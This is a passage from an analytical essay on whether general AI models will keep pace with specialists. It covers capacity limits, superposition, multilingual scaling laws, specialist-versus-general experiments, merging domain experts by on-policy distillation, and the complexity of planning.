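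A developer can also get a fact past the threshold by making it more frequent. Gu and colleagues discarded about 44 percent of the biographies, so each remaining one appeared more often in the same amount of text. In a model with 410 million parameters, this raised accuracy from near zero to about 40 percent. Training a specialist is the extreme case, because all the data is about its own subject. But a general model can gain some of a specialist's advantage if its developer changes the training mixture.

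### Storing more features than dimensions

The rule that a model of width $N$ keeps $N$ features holds for Huang and colleagues' simple model, but language models can store many more. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that these models represent more than fifty thousand tokens, and many more abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. They do this by superposition, in which the directions that represent different features overlap. Only three directions can be at right angles to one another in three-dimensional space, but six can fit if some of them are slightly aligned. The drawback is that when one feature is active, the model also detects a faint trace of others.

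Liu and colleagues trained small models with different amounts of overlap. With little overlap, the models represented the most frequent features well and the rest not at all, much as in the two-task example. With a lot of overlap, they represented all the features imperfectly, and the loss fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. Four families of released language models followed nearly the same rule. A general model with a lot of overlap might therefore learn every task slightly less precisely, rather than fail to learn the rarest ones.

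The geometry suggests that adding features costs surprisingly little. For $\nu$ features in $m$ dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two must be at least

$$\frac{\nu-m}{m(\nu-1)}$$

With 1,000 dimensions, this minimum is about 0.0005 for 2,000 features and 0.001 for 100,000. Fifty times as many features would therefore produce only about twice the overlap, if both sets were arranged as well as the formula allows. Most features are also inactive most of the time, which limits interference further. When a model reads a contract, for example, its features for organic chemistry are mostly inactive and interfere little with the features in use.

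However, these results describe how a model stores features, and a model also has to compute with them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of this research, cautions that the match between small models and language models doesn't show what drives the loss throughout the network, because the measurements concerned the final stage, which turns internal values into predictions. Gu and colleagues also found sharp thresholds in full language models, so overlap evidently doesn't let a model store everything at once.

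### When a general model has enough room

A theorem in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) appears to contradict the case for specialists. It is about excess loss, the part of a model's loss that comes from treating different situations as if they were the same. For example, a model that doesn't distinguish two diseases will have excess loss on questions where they need different treatments. Even a perfect model has some loss, but no excess loss.

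The theorem is that a general model with no excess loss on a mixture of tasks matches every specialist on that specialist's own task. Excess loss can't be negative, so if its average over the tasks is zero, it must be zero on each task, and no specialist can do better than that. A specialist that ignores distinctions needed for other tasks will do worse on those tasks.

This result assumes that the tasks do not compete for capacity. Dalla Riva proves that a model can reach zero excess loss only if it can represent every distinction that any of the tasks requires. The comparison also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of what it represents. A real model may distinguish two diseases internally and still give the wrong answer.

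The theorem and the two-task example are consistent because they describe different amounts of room. If each task had only five features, a general model of width 10 would keep them all and match both specialists exactly. With an endless list of ever weaker features, some gap remains at any finite width. Real tasks probably include both kinds. Arithmetic performance has a ceiling, but weather prediction and medical diagnosis can keep improving in small steps for a very long time.

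Dalla Riva finds that a model without enough room loses distinctions in an order similar to the one Huang and colleagues found. With a penalty for complexity, the model first loses the distinctions that improve its average predictions least for the complexity they add. A distinction that matters greatly in one document out of a million improves the average very little, so it is likely to be dropped early.

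Larger models have room for rarer tasks. Suppose the two-task example includes a third task whose strongest feature has a strength of 1. A model of width 5 represents that feature only if the task makes up at least about 5 percent of the training examples. At width 50, the threshold falls to about 0.06 percent. The model still gives no capacity to a task below the threshold, and a specialist may beat it on that task by a wide margin. Increasing the model's size therefore reduces the number of tasks on which specialists have this advantage, but doesn't eliminate them.

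How close a model is to its limit depends on its size and how much it has been trained. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) took small models with 6 million parameters, trained mostly on English, and trained them further on Spanish. A model first trained on only 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, as long as the researchers penalized changes to its earlier predictions. One first trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. In further experiments, training again on old material reduced forgetting more than using a larger model did, so some apparent shortages of capacity are really problems with the training method.

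Marek and colleagues note that developers often train small models on far more text than is efficient, up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run. These models are the most likely to run short of room, and specialization may help them most. Those who forecast a return to specialized AI expect the shortage in superhuman systems, but those systems may well be much larger.

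## Measured gaps between general and specialized models

Several research groups have trained general models and specialists of the same size and compared them. In comparisons between a multilingual model and a specialist in one of its languages, the specialist's advantage is much larger when both are trained on the same total amount of text than when both are trained on the same amount of text per language. With the same total, a model for ten languages gets only a tenth as much text in each language as the specialist gets in its one. With the same amount per language, the general model trains ten times as long.

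### Languages

The most detailed measurements come from research on multilingual models. When a model of fixed size takes on more languages, its performance in each tends to decline, which researchers call the "curse of multilinguality". Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied this decline as part of a series of 774 training runs on web text. They trained models of eleven sizes, from about 10 million to 8 billion parameters, on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages with an equal share of text for each, and compared them with models trained on one language. The results fit the formula

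$$L(K,N,D)=L_\infty+\frac{A\,K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $L$ is the loss on one of the languages, $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the amount of training text in the language tested. The other letters are fitted constants. The first fraction is the loss due to limited capacity, and the second is the loss due to limited text.

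The two exponents of $K$ have opposite signs because adding languages causes both interference and positive transfer. With ten languages, interference makes the capacity term 1.29 times as large as with one. Positive transfer makes the data term 0.91 times as large, because text in other languages partly substitutes for text in the language tested.

The factor of 1.29 is the same for every model size, but the term it multiplies shrinks as models grow. Suppose a one-language model has a capacity term of 0.20. Adding nine languages would raise its loss by about 0.06, if the amount of text per language stayed the same and we ignore the benefit of transfer. With ten times the parameters, the capacity term would be about 0.07 and the increase about 0.02. The figures for the larger model assume $\alpha$ is 0.45, the value implied by the multipliers that Longpre and colleagues publish. In the example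 of two tasks with no shared features, the difference also shrank while the ratio persisted, but the ratio for the rare task was 5.36.

The ratio is constant partly because the chosen formula uses a single exponent for all model sizes, which forces it to be. Longpre and colleagues tried several formulas and chose this one because it is easy to interpret and fits well. The fit doesn't show that the exponent would still be 0.11 for a model with a trillion parameters.

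#### What more languages cost

The formula also gives the most compute-efficient way to add languages without increasing the loss on any of them. Quadrupling the number of languages takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text, and therefore about 3.8 times the training compute. Training four times as many separate models would take 4 times the compute. The table extends the calculation to ten and fifty languages, with all figures given as multiples of what a single-language model with the same loss requires.

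| Languages in one model | Parameters | Total text | Training compute | Training compute for separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 9.3 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.6 | 17 | 44 | 50 |

Combining languages saves little training compute, about 4 percent for four languages and 11 percent for fifty. It saves far more memory, because one model for fifty languages needs about a twentieth of the parameters of fifty separate models. But someone who writes only in Hindi would have to run a model 2.6 times as large as a Hindi specialist of the same quality, using roughly 2.6 times the compute per token.

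The same formula applies when the general model has no more parameters than a specialist. If a ten-language model also trains on the same total amount of text, its capacity and data terms are both roughly 1.3 times the specialist's, and the specialist is clearly better. If it instead trains on as much text in each language as the specialist does, its capacity term is still larger but its data term is smaller, and the two differences almost cancel, provided the specialist's developer divided compute efficiently between parameters and text. The general model then nearly matches ten specialists of its own size, using the same training compute as all ten combined.

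This near-tie does not hold for small models trained on far more text than is efficient. Their data term is already small, so transfer can reduce it only slightly, while their capacity term still grows by 29 percent. The formula therefore suggests that these models lose the most from covering many languages.

#### Which languages help each other

Results vary widely between pairs of languages, which averages don't show. Longpre and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter models on text split equally between two languages, and measured how much they needed to match the loss of a one-language model trained on 42 billion tokens. If the second language had no effect, a bilingual model would need 42 billion tokens in the tested language, or 84 billion in total. They measured some pairs directly and estimated the rest from fine-tuning experiments. On average, the bilingual models needed about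 47 billion tokens in the tested language if the two languages shared a script, and about 50 billion if they didn't.

At this size, the typical pair of languages interferes slightly with each other, though related languages are often an exception. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help one another, as do Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but it gains less in return, so an English specialist has a larger advantage over a multilingual model than most other specialists do.

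In small models, training on one language in a pair such as English and Chinese slowed learning of the other, but this effect moved toward zero as the models grew. In pairs that already helped each other, the benefit increased slightly with model size. Longer training made little difference. Within the range tested, more capacity therefore weakened the case for separate models.

Some of the disadvantage of general models comes from the vocabulary. A model reads text as tokens from a fixed list, which had 64,000 entries in these experiments, and a list that covers hundreds of languages has fewer entries for each. Even models trained on only one language generally needed more compute to reach the same loss when they used the multilingual list. A developer could reduce this disadvantage by using a longer list, without training separate models.

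#### Tuning a general model or starting from scratch

Developers can build a specialized model by training a new one or by continuing to train a general one. Longpre and colleagues compared these options using a two-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in about 420 languages. For each language they tested, they trained this general model further on that language and also trained a new model of the same size on that language alone. The general model was better at first, but the new one overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

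This result favors specialists more than it may seem to, because the comparison counts only the compute used after the general model was finished. At the crossover, the new model matched one trained on just as much of the language as well as a trillion tokens of multilingual text. The researchers do not explain why.

However, few languages have enough text for a specialist to reach the crossover without repeating it many times. The collection used in the study contains 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 705 billion of Russian, but only 7.9 billion of Hindi and 0.77 billion of Swahili. A Hindi specialist would have to train on all the Hindi text at least 18 times to reach 144 billion tokens, and a model learns less from each repetition.

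Larger models also need more text to reach the crossover. The compute needed rises with the 1.65th power of model size, so the number of tokens rises with the 0.65th power. A model ten times as large would need about 4.5 times as much text, or between 640 billion and 1.3 trillion tokens. If that trend continues, training from scratch will make sense for a few widely written languages, and tuning a general model will remain better for the rest.

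#### How much room languages need in principle

Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, asked whether the decline is unavoidable. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word or text, and its dimension is the length of that list. They require a good multilingual set of embeddings to meet two conditions. First, the similarities between concepts within a language must have the same order in every language. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in English, the same must be true of the corresponding words in German. Second, across languages, a word must be closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept. They also require words in different languages to have distinct embeddings.

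Their solution represents a word by two lists joined end to end, one for the concept and one for the language:

$$x_{c,\ell}=\frac{z_c\oplus u_\ell}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the list for concept $c$, $u_\ell$ is the list for language $\ell$, and $\oplus$ joins them. Dividing by the square root, where $r$ is the length of $u_\ell$ as a vector, gives every embedding a length of 1. "Dog" and "Hund" share the first part and differ only in the second. The language part can be short because the number of distinguishable lists grows exponentially with the number of entries, just as 13 binary digits are enough to number 7,000 languages. Bafna and colleagues prove that the dimension needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. About 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000.

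The proof assumes that all languages express the same concepts with the same relations among them, which is the opposite extreme from two tasks that share no features. It also counts dimensions, not parameters, and vocabulary still needs more memory with every language added. So the theorem doesn't contradict the measured exponent of 0.11. It shows that a model need not run out of room to arrange concepts. In a small experiment, Bafna and colleagues found that the decline in practice was milder under favorable training conditions.

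#### Adding languages after pretraining

Interference is also weak in the later stages of training, at least for up to ten languages. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 22 mixtures of languages. They did this for two tasks, solving grade-school math problems and writing correctly formatted commands to software tools, for a total of 220 training runs.

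Adding a second language to English improved results in English in 75 percent of cases, with a median gain of 3.4 percentage points in math and 0.9 in writing commands. With more languages, results generally kept improving in low-resource languages (those with little text available) and leveled off in the others. The only clear decline was in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whose results at writing commands improved up to four or five languages and then fell slightly.

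In Spanish and Japanese, the larger models trained on six or nine other languages did about as well as, or better than, models trained on English and the language being tested.

These results overstate the benefit of breadth in one respect, because the comparison did not hold the amount of data fixed. Each added language came with a full set of examples, so a ten-language model trained on ten times as many examples as an English-only one. The extra examples were translations of the same problems, so they added no new mathematics, and the researchers trained each model until it stopped improving. But Dhaliwal and colleagues note that earlier studies, which replaced English examples instead of adding to them, often found that performance in English got worse. The models had also learned many languages in pretraining, so whatever capacity those languages require was already in use.

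### Images, video and documents

Languages overlap more than most tasks do, so results from other kinds of data matter for the wider argument. In 2023, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed early scaling laws for models trained on two types of data together, and *ATLAS* later proposed similar laws for languages.

In a newer paper, *MoEMB*, Cui, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared specialist and general models at several sizes. The models turn images, videos and documents into embeddings that a search system can use to find matching items. The team fine-tuned one specialist on image classification, another on image retrieval, and a general model on the full mixture, which also included video and documents. All the models trained for one pass through their data with the same settings. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the two groups of image tasks.

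| Starting model | Specialists | General model | Gap | Gap in classification | Gap in retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 66.9 | 63.9 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 9 billion parameters | 70.5 | 68.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 35 billion, of which 3.1 billion are active per token | 66.9 | 65.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The specialized models scored higher than the general model in every comparison. The gap shrank by about a third as model size increased from 2 to 9 billion parameters. It also shrank relative to the remaining errors: the general model's shortfall from a perfect score was 9 percent larger than the specialists' at 2 billion parameters and 6.5 percent larger at 9 billion. Nearly all of the narrowing was in classification, while the gap in retrieval barely changed.

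Cui and colleagues read the third row as further evidence that more total capacity closes the gap. But the 35-billion model is a mixture of experts, so it differs from the other two in design as well as size. Its specialists scored no higher than those built from the 2-billion model and 3.6 points lower than those built from the 9-billion one, so the gap may be small because specializing helped them unusually little. The general 35-billion model was also worse than the general 9-billion one, so its small gap would be a poor reason to choose it.

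The researchers also tested whether the general model did worse because its tasks pulled the parameters in opposite directions. On a scale from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (exactly opposite), the average conflict between pairs of task categories was 0.02 and the highest was 0.11. They conclude that the model mainly lacked capacity. But they adapted the models by training small sets of added parameters (about 74 million in the main version of the 35-billion-parameter model) and left most of the original parameters unchanged. The shortage could therefore have been in the added parameters rather than in the model as a whole. If so, training more of the parameters might have reduced the gap without a larger model.

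All these specialists started from general models. The experiment therefore measures how much breadth reduces performance in the last stage of training, when both models already have the same general knowledge. It can't show how either would compare with a specialist trained from scratch.

### Atari games

In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) studied tasks with much less in common. A world model learns to predict how an environment responds to actions, in this case the next screen and reward in an Atari video game. Kim collected 100,000 steps of play from each of 26 games, then trained one model per game and a single model on all 26.

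The single-game models had lower losses than the general model of the same size (24 layers) in all four games that Kim compared directly. Both kinds of model had the same data for each of these games, so the general model's extra data from 25 other games did not make up for having to share its capacity. The theory of interference predicts this result when tasks share few features.

Size affected the two kinds of model differently. Making the single-game models larger improved results in 12 games and made little difference in six. In another six, including *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, larger models did worse because they fitted the limited training data too closely. In the last two, *Pong* and *Qbert*, results got worse and then better as size increased. But once the general model was large enough to fit its training data, making it larger didn't worsen results in any game. Kim suggests that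 the variety of games keeps the model from fitting the peculiarities of any one of them.

Kim scaled the general model up to 1.2 billion parameters and still describes the single-game models as having the lowest losses. However, the general model had only about 46 million parameters for each of the 26 games, while a 24-layer single-game model has roughly 75 million. It would need about 2 billion parameters to match the total size of 26 such models. This amount of scaling did not remove the gap, but a larger general model might.

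The specialists' advantage also depends on finding the right model size for each game, which takes the developer more work. The best *Amidar* model had 8 to 12 layers, while performance on *Assault* was still improving with many more. A developer who used one large size for every game would lose some of the advantage.

Predicting a game is also only part of playing it. Kim trained game-playing programs inside the best single-game models, and their median score was 77 percent of the way from random play to the score of the expert program that had supplied the data. There is no comparable score for programs trained inside the general model. In *Amidar*, *Qbert* and *Demon Attack*, a better single-game model produced a better player, so the general model's higher loss would probably lead to worse play, but how much worse is unknown.

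### Specialists with their own designs

In all these experiments, the specialists had the same architecture as the general model and differed only in what they learned from. Many real specialists, such as AlphaFold, also have an architecture designed for their data. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on whether language models can replace such architectures when given tables, graphs, molecules or proteins as text.

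Language models are competitive in some cases, such as making predictions about tables from only a few examples, but the review finds no evidence that they can replace specialized designs in general. Where researchers directly tested why a language model seemed to match a specialized system, they found that one system had more information, the test data had appeared in the language model's training text, or another component had done the calculation. Tan and colleagues, for example, removed the language model from three well-known systems for forecasting time series, and the much smaller systems that remained forecast as well or better. When Fatemi and colleagues described the same graphs to a language model in different words, its accuracy changed by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task.

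This evidence counts against using language for every kind of data, which is a narrower claim than that general models lose to specialists. A general model can include a component for graphs or protein structures and still serve many unrelated tasks. Rezaee reports that researchers in several fields added such components after text alone proved inadequate, and concludes that specialization has moved to a different part of the system. The review also describes TabPFN, which contains no language model and gets its ability mainly from training on a wide range of synthetic tables. With small adjustments it can also forecast time series, so handling data without language doesn't require a separate design for each problem.

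Rezaee argues that no controlled experiment has yet directly measured the remaining gap between language-based and specialized models, and ends the review by specifying one that would. Rezaee also offers a test of where a system's ability comes from. Removing the language model should severely damage performance if it does the essential calculation, but hardly change performance if another component does. By this test, the language model contributed little in Tan and colleagues' three forecasting systems.

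Removing a component tests a system at one size, but forecasting superhuman AI requires knowing how the gap between general and specialized models changes as both grow. Measuring that would require training both kinds of model at many sizes, with the same data for each task and the same compute, and giving the specialists the best design available for their data. *ATLAS* includes eleven sizes but covers only languages. The image study has two properly comparable sizes, and the Atari study compares specialists with an equally large general model at only one size.

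## Dividing a training budget among domains

Training takes effort as well as memory, and Goldfeder and colleagues rest part of their case on this. Their finite-energy argument, that effort spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each, holds only if every task gets an equal share. A developer could instead give half of the budget to one task, a quarter to the next, an eighth to the one after that, and so on without end. The shares add up to exactly one budget,

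$$\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\cdots=1$$

and every task gets something.

Most tasks on this list get very little. The tenth gets about a thousandth of the budget and the thirtieth about a billionth. However the budget is divided, no more than a hundred tasks can each get one percent, so Goldfeder and colleagues are right that no finite system could do literally everything well. But a specialist that dropped every task except the first could only double that task's share, and Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling a language model's parameters lowered its loss by only about 5 percent. A specialist in the tenth task could raise its share a thousandfold, so specialists again have the most to gain on tasks that the developer of a general model neglects.

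Goldfeder and colleagues use the argument to reject universal intelligence as a goal. But Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of universal intelligence also weights environments unequally, much as Solomonoff induction weights programs. A system could therefore score well on their measure while failing in nearly all of the infinitely many environments.

### What sharing saves

Training on one task can also help with others. Suppose ten domains have a lot in common. Learning what they share, such as language, arithmetic and how to follow instructions, takes 90 units of training, and each domain takes another 10. The table gives the total training needed for several ways to build the systems, and repeats the calculation for domains that need 100 units each.

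| What the developer builds | Cost at 10 units per domain | Cost at 100 units per domain |
|---|---|---|
| One general model for ten domains | 190 | 1,090 |
| Ten specialists, each from scratch | 1,000 | 1,900 |
| Ten specialists branching from one shared base | 190 | 1,090 |
| One specialist from scratch | 100 | 190 |

The general model takes as much compute to train as the ten branches together, because both approaches do the shared learning only once. Training compute therefore gives no reason to prefer one model to ten, and whether to keep the branches as separate products depends on other things, such as the cost of running them. The saving over training from scratch depends on the invented figure of 90 units and can be much smaller in practice. In *ATLAS*, combining ten languages saves only about 7 percent of the training compute.

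A single specialist given all 190 units would use the same budget as the general model but get 100 units of training in its own domain instead of 10. Goldfeder and colleagues expect such concentration to improve performance. They accept the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's observation that methods relying on computing power tend to beat methods relying on human knowledge of a domain. But they argue that a protein system may need less and less built-in knowledge of proteins and still benefit from working only on proteins.

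How much a specialized model benefits from the extra training depends on how fast the returns diminish. If the remaining error is inversely proportional to the 0.1 power of training in the domain, ten times as much training removes 21 percent of it. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root, the same increase removes 68 percent. If the general model already does a task perfectly, there is no error left to remove. The developer also needs enough new data or exercises to use the extra 90 units of training. The budget calculation leaves out interference, because it assumes that a general model can add a tenth domain without getting worse at the other nine.

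### Training specialists in order to merge them

Developers face this conflict in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. By then the model has mostly finished the learning that domains share, and each domain needs its own exercises and rewards. A program can check the answer to a math problem, while a software task needs a working copy of the code to test. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a "see-saw effect" when developers average the parameters of several experts or fine-tune one model on several domains in sequence. Improving the model in one domain may then make it worse in another.

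The Chinese company DeepSeek used to apply reinforcement learning to a mixture of domains. For the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters, it instead trained a separate expert for each domain, including mathematics, programming and following instructions. It fine-tuned each expert and then trained it further by reinforcement learning. Finally, it used a method called on-policy distillation to train a single model, with more than ten of these experts as teachers. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as other models whose developers merged several teachers in this way.

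Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the procedure in detail. All the teachers start as copies of one fine-tuned model, and another copy becomes the student. Once the teachers have finished their own training, their parameters stay fixed, and the training program repeats four steps:

1. It draws prompts from a mixture of all the domains.
2. The student writes an answer to each prompt, and the program records the probabilities that the student gave to possible tokens along the way.
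3. The program passes each answer to the teacher for that domain. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's answer and computes, at every position, the probabilities it would have given to the next token.
4. The program adjusts the student's parameters to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The measure of distance at each position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

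$$\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q_d(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the tokens in the vocabulary, $p$ is the student's probability and $q_d$ is the probability from the teacher for domain $d$. Suppose the student, partway through an equation, gives a plus sign a probability of 0.6 and a minus sign 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then about 0.31, and it falls to zero if the student comes to agree with the teacher.

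"On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself, so it practices continuing after its own mistakes, which it would not do if it only imitated its teachers' answers. The student also gets a correction at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the student matched its teachers after about 25,000 samples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering. The teachers had trained on 150,000 to 175,000 samples each, so merging them required fairly little additional training.

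The method works best when teacher and student have a common origin. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics teacher with a much larger and stronger model from outside the project, the student's average score on two mathematics contests fell from 50.0 to 48.6. The original teacher had raised it to 58.4. Even a common origin may not be enough. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports that students can fail to recover some abilities when their teachers share a starting model but had different kinds of post-training. The student can also lose abilities it had before. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra counter this by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher for areas that no specialist covers.

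### How merged models compare with their teachers

Several groups have compared merged models with the specialists they were made from. Ma and colleagues combined teachers for mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) merged five specialists in visual tasks such as reading documents and finding buttons on a screen. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to operate office and media programs by mouse and keyboard, and *CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did the same with scientific programs. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) fused a mathematics model with a programming model.

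In the table, the specialists' score counts each specialist only in its own domain. The first row uses a scale on which the starting model scores 0 and the specialists score 100. The other rows give average percentages or points out of 100.

| Study | Domains | Specialists | Merged model | One model trained on all domains at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 3 | 100 | 94 | 88 |
| Chang and colleagues | 5 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 65.9 |
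| Yang and colleagues | 2 | 62.8 | 61.1 | – |
| *SEAgent* | 5 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 30.6 |
| *CODA* | 4 | 14.4 | 21.0 | – |

The merged model has no more parameters than any one of its teachers, and wherever it falls short of them, the gap is small. Training on all the domains at once did worse in each of the three studies that report it. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the jointly trained model gained about an eighth less than the specialists, even though it had about as many samples in each domain as the specialist did. Training on the domains one after another was worse still, scoring 78, and the model lost some of its mathematical ability during the later stage of software training. Chang and colleagues' comparison is less even because their jointly trained model had only supervised fine-tuning, while every specialist also had reinforcement learning.

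Training a model on several domains together does not always make them interfere with each other. In *REGEN*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics, programming and instruction following, either together or one domain at a time. The single-domain models scored higher on three of five tests, by less than two points, and the joint model scored higher on the other two, by 0.3 points or less. Both kinds of model learned from a fixed record of attempts by earlier specialist models, so part of the interference in other studies may come from live reinforcement learning rather than limited capacity.

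#### How one layer can serve two specialists

The method of Yang and colleagues suggests why merging loses so little. A linear layer of a network multiplies its input $x$ by a table of parameters $W$. For each layer, they look for the single table that best reproduces the outputs of all the specialists:

$$\min_{W}\ \sum_{d} w_d\,\mathbb{E}_{d}\,\lVert Wx-W_d\,x\rVert^2$$

Here $W_d$ is the table of specialist $d$, $\mathbb{E}_d$ is the average over the inputs the layer receives while that specialist processes its own answers, and $w_d$ is the weight given to the domain. A formula gives the solution directly, so the merged model needs no further training. If the two specialists' inputs lie in perpendicular directions, one table can reproduce both specialists exactly, so conflicts between them arise only where their inputs overlap.

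The fused model came within two points of the relevant specialist on five of the seven tests. Its largest losses were on two difficult mathematics contests, where it scored 38.3 percent against the specialist's 43.3, and 27.5 percent against 30.8. A loss confined to the hardest problems would matter a lot for superhuman systems, but the first contest has 30 problems and each model answered each problem four times, so the five-point gap is six answers out of 120. The two models tied on another, similar contest.

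#### When the student beats its teachers

The agents in *SEAgent* and *CODA* outscored their teachers, which might suggest that breadth itself helps. In *SEAgent*, the merged agent had a further round of reinforcement learning across all five programs. Its higher score is still fairly good evidence of positive transfer, because the specialists' gains had leveled off after three rounds and more of the same training would probably not have brought them up to its level.

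The evidence from *CODA* is weaker. Its general agent learned from about 770 attempts by the specialists, after an automated judge had removed the failures. Imitating only successes can improve a student even without data from other domains, so a specialist retrained on its own successes might have improved too.

Results from MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, are mixed. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on seven tests for which Xiaomi had trained a separate teacher model. The merged model beat the best teacher on five of them, including a mathematics contest on which it scored 84.4 to the teacher's 82.6. On a test of finding obscure facts on the web, however, it rose only from 42.5 to 45.4, while the teacher scored 51.7, so merging passed on less than a third of the teacher's gain. Xiaomi also combines distillation with rewards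 for correct answers by default, so the merged model may have learned some things that its teachers had not.

Training in one domain can improve performance in others, so it is harder to say how a budget is divided. Chang and colleagues made their document specialist by training the joint model further on documents with reinforcement learning. The specialist's score on science and mathematics rose from 64.7 to 71.5, while its score on finding screen elements fell from 77.3 to 76.1. Xiaomi likewise found that training MiMo-V2-Flash on software tasks improved its mathematics and general reasoning.

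### Whether more training in one domain would pay

These comparisons train each specialist on its own budget and then merge the results. In the cost model, the harder test is to compare a general system with a specialist that uses the entire budget on one domain. Ma and colleagues trained their three teachers on about half a million samples in total, but they did not train a mathematics specialist on that many.

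Their second round of training comes closest. They took the merged model, trained it again as separate specialists in mathematics and in instruction following, and merged those. The first mathematics specialist had gained 9.3 points over the starting model, and the second finished only 0.7 points above the first. In instruction following, the first specialist had gained 23.5 points and the second added another 1.6. Because the merged model was slightly weaker in mathematics than the first specialist, the figures may understate what uninterrupted training would achieve. Still, they suggest steeply diminishing returns for a model with 30 billion parameters.

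Extra training in a domain can also hurt performance in that domain. Chen and colleagues' programming specialist solved 66.5 percent of one set of problems on the first attempt, up from 55.5 percent before training. But the share it solved at least once in ten attempts fell from 73.8 to 70.1 percent, and on another set that share fell from 84.9 to 76.7 percent. The researchers attribute this to a loss of variety, since a model that keeps giving the same answer gains little from further attempts. For work such as searching for a proof or a drug, where one success in many attempts is enough, the specialist could be worse than the model it came from.

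A larger supply of training tasks can postpone the leveling off. Xiaomi's model kept improving at repairing software as its training expanded to about 120,000 tasks, each with tests to check the result. A domain with plenty of new, checkable tasks could therefore use the extra 90 units well, while one with a few thousand probably could not. But all of these specialists began as copies of broadly trained models, so the results are weak evidence about a specialist that spends its whole budget, including pretraining, on one field.

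### Planning in the worst case

The compute budget for running a system must cover finding a plan, which Goldfeder and colleagues argue is intractable in the worst case. They base this on Tom Bylander's 1994 work on classical planning and a 1998 paper by Michael Littman and colleagues on planning when actions have uncertain results. They grant that planning often works in practice, and conclude only that there is no reason to expect generality across arbitrary environments to take little computation.

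A classical planning problem consists of a list of facts that can be true or false, a set of actions that change them, and a goal. Thirty facts allow about a billion situations, and every additional fact doubles that number. For some problems, even the shortest solution is very long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, or about 18 quintillion for 64 discs.

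Restricting the type of problem can make it much easier to solve. Consider a student planning a degree in which some courses require others. Passing a course never cancels an earlier pass, so no action makes a true fact false. A planner can add every course whose requirements the student has met, and repeat until the degree is complete or no new course becomes available. This takes at most $n$ rounds with $n$ courses, so a specialist that handles only problems of this type never has to solve an intractable one.

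The restriction itself makes the problem easy, and a general system can use it too. It can read the list of actions, check whether any of them makes a true fact false, and apply the fast method if none does. If it has ten fast methods and cannot tell which one fits, it can run them in turn, a little at a time. This takes at most about ten times as long as running the right one from the start. A factor of ten can matter commercially, but it is small compared with the worst cases in this argument. If the work doubles with each added fact, adding just three or four facts increases it by about as much.

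Specialization does not remove the hard cases within a specialist's own domain. A machine built only for the Tower of Hanoi still has to make about 18 quintillion moves to transfer 64 discs. Narrow problems such as scheduling a large factory or routing a fleet of trucks can also be hard. When they are, specialists and general systems both have to accept approximate plans, and the better system is the one that finds better approximations in the time available.

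The specialist keeps an advantage when an easy case is hard to recognize. Someone who builds a course planner knows in advance that a passed course stays passed. A general model given the same problem as three pages of university regulations may not notice this, and may search far more possibilities than it needs to. A user can remove much of this disadvantage by stating the rule in the prompt or by giving the model a course planner as a tool.

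## When a trade-off would favor specialists at higher capability

Limited memory, data and computing power can all make a model that covers more tasks worse at each one, but none of these limits implies that this loss grows as systems improve. The forecast that specialists will return depends on that growth. It requires that today's general models still have room to improve at everything and that future ones will not.

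### Inside the frontier and on it

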